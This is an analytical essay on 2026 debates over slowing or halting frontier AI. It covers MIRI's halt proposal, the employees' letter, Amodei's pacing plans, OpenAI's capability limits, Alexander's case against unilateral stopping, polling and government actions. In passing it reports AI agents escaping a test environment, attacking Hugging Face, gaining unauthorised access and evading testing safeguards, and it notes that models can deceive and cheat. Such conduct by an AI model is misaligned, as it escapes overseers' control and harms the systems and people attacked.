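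Greenblatt's plans are a general strategy, not a response to MIRI. His colleague Shlegeris responded to MIRI directly in the review that advised readers to skip the part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* about the remedy. Redwood's researchers can therefore see a long international slowdown as the best outcome and still dislike MIRI's case for one.

### Evaluators and grant-makers

Several of the best-known AI safety organisations work mainly on something other than a halt. METR, for example, evaluates AI systems. Its estimate of the acceleration at Anthropic has already been used to argue for a drastic slowdown, but measuring the speed of AI progress does not commit METR to any policy for reducing it.

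The Center for AI Safety organised the extinction statement of May 2023. MIRI quotes it in *The Problem* and then argues for aggressive government action, but someone who signed the statement might equally prefer better testing or slower progress.

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, pays for a large share of the field's research. Its main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, gave MIRI $10 million in early 2026. The gift does not make a halt Coefficient Giving's policy, since a donor can value an organisation's work without agreeing with its whole programme. An organisation that evaluates models or makes grants may want a halt, oppose one or have no view, so its focus on that work does not show that it opposes one.

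### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the total later reached 1,386. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and the chief scientists of Meta AI and the AI company Thinking Machines.

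According to the letter, companies may be close to automating AI research, after which progress might outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the means to slow them all down together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to control the speed of automated AI research at all the leading companies.

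The letter's proposal is close to MIRI's off switch. Both require ways to find out who is training what and to make a slowdown binding on rivals, and MIRI's work on verification would be useful for either. But MIRI wants the off switch as a step towards a halt, while the letter asks only for the option to slow down. It names no event that would require a slowdown, so the signatories' employers could comply with it fully and still start larger training runs.

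Some signatories wanted more than the letter asked for. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that people had to coordinate to slow the race in order "to survive". John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought that pacing would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse.

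OpenAI as a company also backed the letter's aim. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it said that AI development might accelerate so much "at some point in the future" that the world would need to pace it. By September, Pachocki thought that point was near. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer".

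### Anthropic's proposals

Amodei (2026) published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in the same month. He gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

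His plan has three steps. First, every frontier company would give outside evaluators much the same access as its employees have. He compares this to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

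Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were so weak that studying their alignment was like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers could learn a great deal from them. He believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

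This argument answers people who wanted a pause in 2023 for the sake of research. It is less of an answer to Yudkowsky, who wanted to keep anyone from training the dangerous models. It also does not count against a halt today, because MIRI's draft would let researchers keep and study existing models without building stronger ones. Amodei's case against a halt therefore has to rest on the other reasons he gave in November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes it can be built safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

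Amodei and MIRI disagree about whether frontier AI development should continue while the evidence on safety is unclear. Amodei would continue until he was convinced that safety was impossible, while MIRI would stop until experts were convinced that it had been achieved.

The essay also announced that Anthropic had delayed *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. According to the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Anthropic wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, and no incident had prompted the delay. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the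 company would extend the delay if necessary and, as an experiment, wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on more capable ones.

Amodei considered the six-week delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, about 5–7% of its length, though he thought his project's model slightly underestimated the effect. The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Researchers can improve their methods in that time, so the run starts from a better position.

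The waiting period may do more, because it affects the process that speeds up research. Lifland's project estimated that if Anthropic kept to a 14-day wait for every new model, AI that fully automates AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all office work about four weeks later. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would raise the first delay to about two months and the second to between three and a half and five months. These are middle estimates from very uncertain forecasts, but even the longest delay is far shorter than the decades MIRI thinks a halt might have to last.

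Amodei wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but he wanted to gain a year or two. A slowdown that long would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down too. He hopes to slow China by negotiating with it on safety and keeping American export controls on chips. MIRI's draft would instead make it easier for China to buy chips, in return for inspections and a halt that bound both countries. Whether a company should stop alone despite such a race is a separate dispute. Irving (2026) defends doing so under certain conditions in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*.

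### OpenAI's limits

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that companies agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies could pass each limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

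Altman and Brockman adopted a measure that Pachocki had suggested a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. The measure is *perplexity*, which shows how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the fragments that really came next the probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

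Suppose a model gave three successive fragments probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely fragments. Better models score lower, and a perfect one would score 1.

Unlike MIRI's limit on FLOP, a limit on perplexity would not become looser as methods improved, because a better model would also predict text better and reach the limit sooner. But developers can only measure a model's perplexity after training it, a problem that MIRI's limit avoids. Further training can also make a model much better at hacking or mathematics without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a dangerous system might stay within the limit.

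Altman and Brockman want development to continue, so the proposal is also not a halt. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". OpenAI did temporarily pause the training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from an isolated test environment, and it has asked for shared standards on when development "should slow or stop". But the November proposal does not specify who would check the companies or what would happen to one that broke the rules.

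It also doesn't specify the first limit, which is the most important number. Altman and Brockman would base that limit on whether people can still monitor what models do. If companies set it at about the level of today's models and none could show adequate safeguards, frontier development would stop until one could, which is not far from what MIRI wants. If they set it well above today's models, the agreement would restrict nobody for some time.

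## Does campaigning for a halt reduce safety if no halt comes?

Asking governments for an international halt need not make anyone less safe if they refuse. The danger comes from demanding that careful AI companies stop by themselves and that their worried employees resign, because less careful companies might then build superintelligence first. Scott Alexander argued against that demand in October 2026, but his objection applies only in part to MIRI, which directs its own demand at governments.

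### Plan A, Plan C and SURA

*Against SURA* (Alexander 2026) sorts plans for surviving AI into two groups. *Plan A* is to work for a global pause, hopefully lasting decades, during which people would solve alignment, make humans more intelligent, or make the pause permanent. Alexander supports Plan A, and MIRI's draft agreement is an example of it. In his dialogue *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a supporter keeps proposing that America and China both stop training new models, and an opponent keeps answering that China would race ahead while America paused alone.

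*Plan C* is for a world where no global pause comes in time. Companies that take alignment seriously stay as far ahead as they can of those that don't. On the brink of superintelligence, they pause together for as long as their joint lead lasts and "burn the lead" on alignment research. They pause that late so they can use very advanced AIs for the research. Just before the others catch up, they release a superintelligence, which they hope is aligned. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if the race goes on.

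*SURA*, short for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", is Alexander's name for the idea that the only ethical course is to stop regardless of what others do, with no plan for what happens if they continue. Under SURA, careful companies should stop alone. Their worried employees should quit, including those who work on alignment and those who think their employer is better than its rivals. Countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect others to carry on. The term refers to a set of ideas, not one organisation's programme.

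### The argument against SURA

Mowshowitz, who disagrees with most of it, restated Alexander's case at length in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026). In outline it runs:

1. Plan A gives the best chance of survival, so people should try for it.
2. Plan A will probably fail, and a large share of the futures in which humanity survives are ones where somebody carried out Plan C well.
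3. Plan C works only if careful companies are ahead, are willing to spend their lead on alignment, and have good alignment teams.
4. SURA would take careful companies out of the race and careful people out of the companies.
5. SURA adds little or nothing to the chance of a global pause, and may even reduce it.

*Conclusion:* people should campaign for a global pause without telling careful companies and employees to drop out.

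Alexander thinks opinion has swung too far toward Plan A. Until about 2023, people in AI safety mostly prepared for Plan C because a global pause seemed unlikely. After ChatGPT they put more effort into Plan A, which he thinks was right. But he complains that newcomers now either don't know that anyone took Plan C seriously or suspect it was a trick to speed up AI.

### When is the trade worth making?

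The arithmetic behind MIRI's turn to politics in 2023 also applies here. As before, *q* is the chance of a halt, *r* the chance of success with one, and *p* the chance of success without one. Suppose an action raises *q* by *a* and lowers *p* by *b*. The chance of a good outcome, *qr* + (1 − *q*)*p*, then changes by

*a*(*r* − *p*) − *b*(1 − *q*) + *ab*

When both changes are small, the last term hardly matters, and the action helps only if

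*a*(*r* − *p*) > *b*(1 − *q*)

In this invented example, a careful company and a careless one are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The careful one then stops alone, and the publicity raises the chance of a halt from 5% to 6%. As in the earlier example, *r* is 60%. The table uses the full formula.

| | Pessimist | Moderate |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success if the careful company is first | 2.5% | 25% |
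| Chance of success if the careless company is first | 1.5% | 15% |
| *p* before the careful company stops | 2% | 20% |
| *p* afterwards | 1.5% | 15% |
| Good outcome before | 4.90% | 22.00% |
| Good outcome afterwards | 5.01% | 17.70% |
| Rise in *q* needed to break even | 0.8 points | 10.6 points |

The pessimist and the moderate agree that the company's exit would reduce the fallback by a quarter. The pessimist's fallback is already very small, so raising *q*, the chance of a halt, by one point would more than make up for the loss. For the moderate, the chance of a halt would have to triple. They also disagree about Alexander's second step. Before the company stops, futures without a halt account for about 86% of the moderate's total chance of success, but only 39% of the pessimist's.

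A book or a briefing for Congress is different because it doesn't lead any careful company to stop. If *b* is zero, any rise in *q* is a gain for both of them. Such campaigning could still lower *p* indirectly, by drawing money and people away from alignment research or by convincing young researchers that the work is hopeless, as some readers of Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" complained.

### Does stopping alone hurt the fallback at all?

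Mowshowitz agrees that much of humanity's chance lies outside Plan A, and considers this Alexander's best point. But he expects reasonable forms of SURA to help Plan C too, on balance, although extreme forms could ruin it. In the formula, he thinks *b* is probably negative, while Alexander thinks *a* may be negative. The pessimist and the moderate should both welcome a company's decision to stop if only Mowshowitz is right, and oppose it if only Alexander is right. Neither has much evidence, because no leading company has ever stopped for good.

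Mowshowitz also argues that the world should prepare for both plans, but that an individual or organisation may do more good by concentrating on one. This is a reasonable defence of MIRI's focus on a halt, provided that its work doesn't undermine other people's work on the fallback.

He also objects on moral grounds that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason not to stop. The break-even condition can't resolve this objection because it covers only outcomes, and many people believe some acts are wrong even when somebody worse would otherwise commit them.

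Katja Grace, known for her surveys of AI researchers, thinks people worry too much about stopping AI. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), she argues that the harm from too much regulation would be tiny compared with the harm from too little, and that a world that stopped AI would be unlikely to keep it stopped for an extremely long time. This is a good reply to people who fear a worldwide halt, but it doesn't address Alexander's objection to a halt that binds only the careful developers.

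### How much lead is there to lose?

How well Plan C works depends on how large a lead the leading companies have. Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger who sides with Alexander, argues in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) that companies need a lead to take precautions that would set them back, such as closer monitoring during training or a delay when something looks risky. He expects that if the leaders paused now, the others would catch up and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.) Decker also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, so in his view a pause today would use up the lead long before anyone needed it.

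The lead may be very short, though. CA23, a LessWrong user, thinks Anthropic is in effect following something like Plan C, and predicts in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026) that it will have less than a month of lead to use. That is very little time for a problem that MIRI thinks could take generations to solve. If CA23 is right, there is little lead for SURA to destroy, but also less reason to hope for success without a halt.

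Companies could gain more time by pausing together. Alexander wants the leading American companies to coordinate because a joint pause might last as long as their lead over Chinese companies, which Amodei says is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On 12 September, the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours of one another, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). None of those endorsements included a promise to stop at a particular point.

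### Pauses with conditions

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In the version Irving defends, a leading company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research. It defines the pause to suit its own teams and offers to adapt the definition later so that other companies and countries can join. It moves the affected staff to alignment and product work. If nobody else pauses, it resumes training.

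Protesters often ask for less than Irving's version, in which a company stops first and waits to see whether its rivals follow. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gives the example of demanding that chief executives commit to pausing if everyone else does. A company that makes this promise loses nothing until its rivals agree.

Irving disputes that it is easier to get a company to promise to stop if others do than to get it to stop on its own. A company that had made the promise would have to decide from ambiguous evidence about its rivals' intentions whether they had really stopped, and companies seldom act on that kind of evidence. A company can stop on its own without making that judgment, but it must later judge whether its rivals have responded or are only saying so.

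Irving's version answers the most serious part of Alexander's objection, since the careful company keeps its staff and can rejoin the race, but the pause still uses up the company's lead. A company with a one-month lead that paused for three months in vain would resume about two months behind. It would also have spent that time working with weaker AIs than the ones Plan C would use for alignment research. A short pause, or one by a company with a long lead, would do much less harm.

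Companies have already tried limited pauses. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that by early September 2026 Anthropic had joined OpenAI in temporarily halting reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. In November Anthropic announced its six-week training delay. These cases show that a company can stop some of its work without collapsing. They are weak evidence that one company's pause leads others to pause, because the reinforcement learning halts came after agents acted on the internet without permission, which gave each company reason to stop whatever its rival did.

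### Is Plan C a race by another name?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, counts Alexander among his heroes but found Plan C disturbing. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he compares it with an openly domineering post by an American technology entrepreneur. He writes that Alexander's version sounds much wiser, but that in practice both amount to the argument that powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, and so we should build it first.

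Buterin appeals to Alexander's own earlier essays, which distinguished methods that work better for people who are right, such as logical debate, from methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. He places racing in the second group, because a Chinese company that trusted itself more than it trusted Anthropic could adopt Plan C for the same reasons, and then both companies would speed up.

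That would also shorten the time available for a treaty. So Plan C can damage Plan A, just as SURA can damage Plan C, and the break-even condition applies in both cases. If racing by a careful company raises *p* but lowers *q*, the moderate may approve while the pessimist objects.

Alexander answered that he would prefer a mutual pause that included governments or, failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to arrange one. But if attempts at a bargain failed, he did not think people should then make the better side surrender. He compared this to asking Ukraine to give up because war is evil, or asking one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

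Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers other comparisons. In one, drug cartels are preparing to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens prepares to overthrow it first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether a government that had defeated the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them as well.

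The analogies differ in how dangerous it is for the better side to win. Ukraine's weapons won't destroy Ukraine if it wins the war. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that it makes no difference who builds a superintelligence, the comparison with Ukraine fails. If a careful company has a much better chance of aligning one, as the moderate in the table believes, Alexander's comparison is fairer.

### Should worried employees quit?

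A single employee's departure changes much less than a company's. Yair Halberstadt, a software engineer, argues in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!* (2026) that the companies have plenty of talented applicants, so a boycott wouldn't slow them down at all. Whoever was hired instead would care less about extinction, he argues, and would be more likely to patch the current model than to study methods that might work on a superintelligence. Halberstadt also thinks that an insider has more influence, and that resigning from a job attracts more attention than declining to apply for one. He advises people to announce in advance what would make them leave, so that their friends can hold them to it.

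A commenter, RationalElf, drew the opposite conclusion from the same premise, arguing that if someone equally good would take the job, a worried researcher is free to do something more useful. RationalElf doubted that an equally good replacement would be found, having seen alignment posts go unfilled or go to weaker candidates, but still thought people at outside groups such as METR probably reduced the risk more than most companies' alignment staff did. Halberstadt replied that anyone with a better safety job should keep it, and that his advice was for people who would otherwise do ordinary software work.

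He is less sure how to treat people who make models more capable. He considers that work obviously bad, but admits that his arguments about replacement and influence might seem to justify it too. Plan C supports such work more than he does, because a careful company needs good capabilities researchers to stay ahead.

Mowshowitz thinks resigning with a public warning obviously raises awareness. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September reached the press, but so did *Pacing the Frontier*, whose signatories raised the alarm without leaving their jobs. An employee can sign many letters but resign only once, so there is a case for waiting to resign until it would have the most effect.

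### MIRI's own position

MIRI shares Alexander's doubts about relying on one company's restraint, so it asks governments to stop everyone at once. Its *Do not accept* campaign makes a similar appeal to the public. rcc quotes Bourgon as saying that the companies were racing to build superintelligence and that the public had never agreed to the risks.

MIRI comes closer to SURA on what countries should do, because its governance researchers suggested that the United States could begin a pause alone. But they meant this as a step towards an agreement, much as Lifland does. Their proposal is therefore more like Irving's pause than a duty to stop whatever China does.

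Some MIRI staff have criticised the companies harshly. Rob Bensinger has criticised Anthropic, as well as effective altruists for supplying leading AI companies with money and talent. He normally posts his own views rather than MIRI's, and he still thought effective altruism's overall effect on AI risk was probably positive. Criticising a company is also different from telling everyone who works on alignment there to resign.

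Like SURA, MIRI has no plan for making a continuing race safe. Its second choice, the off switch, also depends on governments. This follows from MIRI's pessimism, since someone who expects any superintelligence to kill everyone sees little in Plan C to protect. People with more hope for Plan C can still support MIRI's campaign, because asking a senator for a treaty does not reduce a careful company's lead. They would have more reason to object if MIRI persuaded the companies' best alignment researchers to leave while the race continued.

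## What has changed in politics since 2023, and can MIRI take credit?

By December 2026, most Americans wanted AI to develop more slowly, and leaders at the United Nations were warning about losing control of it. But no government had agreed to a halt or was known to be negotiating one. The closest example of a government shutting off AI came in June, when the United States made Anthropic withdraw two models for nearly three weeks. MIRI probably helped bring the idea of a ban on superintelligence to legislators' attention, but there is little evidence that it caused the larger changes.

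### What Americans told pollsters

In late September 2026, 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a survey of 2,140 people, found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. The question did not mention extinction, and people can dislike the pace of AI for other reasons. For *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) interviewed a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was that self-driving trucks would take jobs, including his own.

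Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could be "somewhat concerned" about what AI could potentially do, so the 73% total doesn't show that most Americans think extinction is likely. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own, which is MIRI's main fear.

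The same poll asked what American AI companies should do. Thirty per cent wanted them to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Even the stricter option is a pause in one country that could end once good tests existed, which is much less than the international halt MIRI wants. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found that month that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. Still, International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports that 81% of respondents to the Quinnipiac survey thought safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of AI, while 14% thought the opposite.

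Polls with different questions cannot show a trend. In September, for instance, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) gave a figure ten points below Quinnipiac's, which need not mean that opinion moved within the month. The best comparison over several years comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*:

| Concerned that AI could end humanity | 2023 | 2026 |
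|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 42% | 61% |
| Conservatives | 45% | 44% |

Liberals and conservatives were about equally worried about AI in 2023, and almost all the change since then has been among liberals. Quinnipiac, which asked a different question, found in September that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. That was little changed from March, although OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in between.

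In its 2024 communications strategy, MIRI assumed that public demand for regulation makes regulation more likely, because politicians want to please voters. That demand now exists, but neither party has much to gain from it yet. In an AP-NORC poll, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans, and 39% neither.

### What governments have done

None of the main political events of 2026 amounts to a halt, and only two are steps towards an off switch.

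| Event | Date | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| British and Canadian lawmakers support a campaign against superintelligence | By late 2026 | Neither |
| US executive order on access to models before release | June 2026 | Step towards an off switch |
| World leaders' call for control of frontier AI | September 2026 | Neither yet, though it proposes a step |
| US midterm elections | November 2026 | Neither |
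| Paris declaration | November 2026 | Small step towards an off switch |

The British and Canadian lawmakers who back ControlAI's campaign are a small minority of their parliaments, and some may not want a ban. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, including whether Britain should pursue an international moratorium. An opinion piece in The Spectator Australia cited the debates as a sign of political will in Westminster, but conceded that the prime minister's office had "not yet caught up". Britain also lacks some of the powers an off switch would need. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, pointed out that the government's AI Security Institute can test models only if the companies agree. It called for Britain to ban superintelligence development at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere.

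The United States has gone further in practice, even though its president opposes slowing down. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before their release. The order says it does not create a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as de facto licensing.

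This showed that a government could make a leading company withdraw a model from customers at short notice. But an off switch also has to be able to stop training, and a rule about releases does not stop a company from training a dangerous model and using it internally. Other countries would find it hard to build on the American system, because as late as November the administration was refusing to release information about it.

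In September AI dominated the opening of the UN General Assembly. A UN scientific panel had warned in June that AI could cause catastrophic harm, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*. By September the panel was describing existing safeguards as "unravelling", according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). The Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing" in his farewell address, and Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. Amodei told the UN that poorly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported.

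The most specific document of the week was the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its first signatories were leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada and South Africa, and the president of the European Commission. They asked companies for mandatory testing before release and governments for shared reporting of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, make verification possible, and convene states when AI passed certain levels of ability. Such an institution could do some of the work MIRI's draft gives to its technical body, but for now it is only a suggestion, and the document does not mention a halt.

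Another weakness is that the United States, China and Britain did not sign, and MIRI's draft cannot take effect without the first two. The Netherlands did sign, and it could matter a great deal because ASML's chipmaking machines come from there. Responding for the Future of Life Institute in *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) said that companies should immediately limit the use of recursive self-improvement, which the leaders had not asked for.

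Six governments went into more detail in Paris on 9 November. In the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), they and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing risks such as loss of control. They would publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Shared tests would help governments decide when to use an off switch, but governments would still need to build one. The declaration's stated aim is to lay the foundations for "safe adoption", and it describes advanced AI as an unprecedented source of economic progress.

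The US midterm elections the same month could matter more. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027. At least one Democratic senator, Chris Van Hollen, had said in September that the country should "pump the brakes" until it had rules, including mandatory safeguards and testing. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), strong AI legislation had become much more likely, and campaign groups that favoured AI safety had done well while the industry's had done poorly. But a bill would need Trump's signature, or two-thirds of each house to override his veto. Ortutay and Sanders reported that he opposed a slowdown because China might gain an advantage. Slightly fewer than half of Americans considered competing with China a very important aim of AI policy, while about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control.

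### Other explanations for the change

Most of this could have happened without MIRI. One cause is better models, as MIRI acknowledged after ChatGPT's release. Since then, AI agents have also begun to break into real companies' computers. The leaders' call cites systems that evaded testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access, as well as warnings from leading scientists and executives about the pace of development. The signatories could have been persuaded by either reason without having read MIRI's work.

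Individuals and other campaigns have reached large audiences too. *What will actually cause AI to 'kill all humans'* (Geudens, 2026) reproduces Jacob Coxon's post announcing his resignation from Anthropic, which had 167 million views. MIRI reported only millions of views for all its book interviews combined. *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (Axios, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the AI Futures Project's scenario "AI 2027", though the administration has not adopted the project's proposals. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, Obama's national security adviser, among the first signatories of the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement. Support from both left and right is therefore not a sign of MIRI's influence in particular.

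Concerns about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots probably did more than fear of extinction to make AI an election issue. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) names those three concerns as the subjects candidates campaigned on. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all. These votes may impede AI companies more than any official statement of 2026 has, although a company can often build elsewhere.

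MIRI can claim little credit for the data centre votes. At a book talk by the technology critic Paris Marx, Wennerberg asked why the people protesting against data centres had so little to do with those who fear extinction, and the audience laughed. Wennerberg wrote that very few people outside a small community take the extinction warnings very seriously. One audience is weak evidence, particularly against a poll in which 38% were very concerned about human survival. But people can tell a pollster they are worried about extinction and still oppose data centres to protect their water supply.

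None of these causes explains the polls completely. Liberals and conservatives saw the same models and read about the same incidents, yet only liberals became more worried about the end of humanity. A Republican president's hostility to regulation may have kept conservatives from becoming more worried, or liberals may have come to distrust AI companies for other reasons and then believed worse things about their products. Steve Bannon praised the book, but the figures don't suggest that it won over many conservatives, though nobody knows how worried they would have been without the book.

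### What would show that MIRI made a difference?

The most convincing evidence of MIRI's influence would be a law or treaty that adopted something distinctive from MIRI's draft, such as its limit on training runs, its registration of small clusters or its restrictions on research. The leaders' call contains none of these. Other groups have also asked for testing, incident reports and verification, so an official who wants those things may have learned about them elsewhere.

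Officials citing MIRI's work to explain a decision would also be good evidence of its influence. The clearest public example so far is Brad Sherman holding up *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in Congress, which shows that one legislator thought the book worth displaying but did not change a law. In the book's online supplement, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that various Washington officials agree with them but cannot solve the problem unless far more officials get involved. This is hard to check because the officials are unnamed. MIRI may have persuaded them, or they may have invited MIRI to meet because they already agreed.

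The order of events is also weak evidence of MIRI's influence. A Canadian parliamentary committee invited Bourgon to testify in November 2025, and ten months later Canada's prime minister signed the leaders' call. But leaders from Kenya, Kazakhstan and Iceland also signed, and MIRI is not known to have lobbied in those countries. In Paris, four civil society groups signed alongside the governments and companies, including Yoshua Bengio's organisation, LawZero, but not MIRI. Bengio has praised the book, but his own warnings came two years before it and helped to push MIRI into politics.

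MIRI's earlier influence is easier to see. The community that grew around Yudkowsky's early blog posts includes many of the researchers who now advise or criticise the AI companies. Some of the scientists and executives the leaders' call refers to may owe their worries partly to him. That would be a considerable achievement of MIRI's work before 2023, but it is not evidence that its later campaign works. The campaign's more distinctive contribution is the draft agreement. Nobody is negotiating over it, but if governments became frightened enough to want a halt, they would have a detailed text to start from.

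### How far away is a halt?

AI development has continued. On 9 November, the day it signed the Paris declaration, Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company reported that the model matched or beat human professionals on 41.3% of real freelance projects in a test, up from 2.5% for the best agent in October 2025. Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model is small compared with that change.

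The stock of AI chips is growing too, and electricity gives a rough idea of how fast. The International Energy Agency expects data centres to use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, up from about 485 in 2025, with AI responsible for about three quarters of the increase, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Suppose that every new AI chip were an H100 that ran all year and needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the rest of the computer. Then

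0.75 × (1,000 − 485) ≈ 386 terawatt-hours a year ≈ 44 gigawatts

44 gigawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 31 million H100s.

Newer chips do more computation for the same power, so the real increase in computing power would probably be larger. Inspectors could easily find most of these chips because they will sit in enormous buildings. But a country that expelled the inspectors would have far more chips to use, and if a similar share were smuggled away, more chips would go missing too.

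Diplomacy moves much more slowly. Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI* reported that in September 2025 more than 200 people, including ten Nobel laureates, called for international limits on AI by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments had produced statements and a promise of shared tests. The closest comparison is with autonomous weapons, a narrower and more familiar problem. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reported that on 21 November, after 13 years of discussion, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for these weapons but did not decide whether the rules would be binding.
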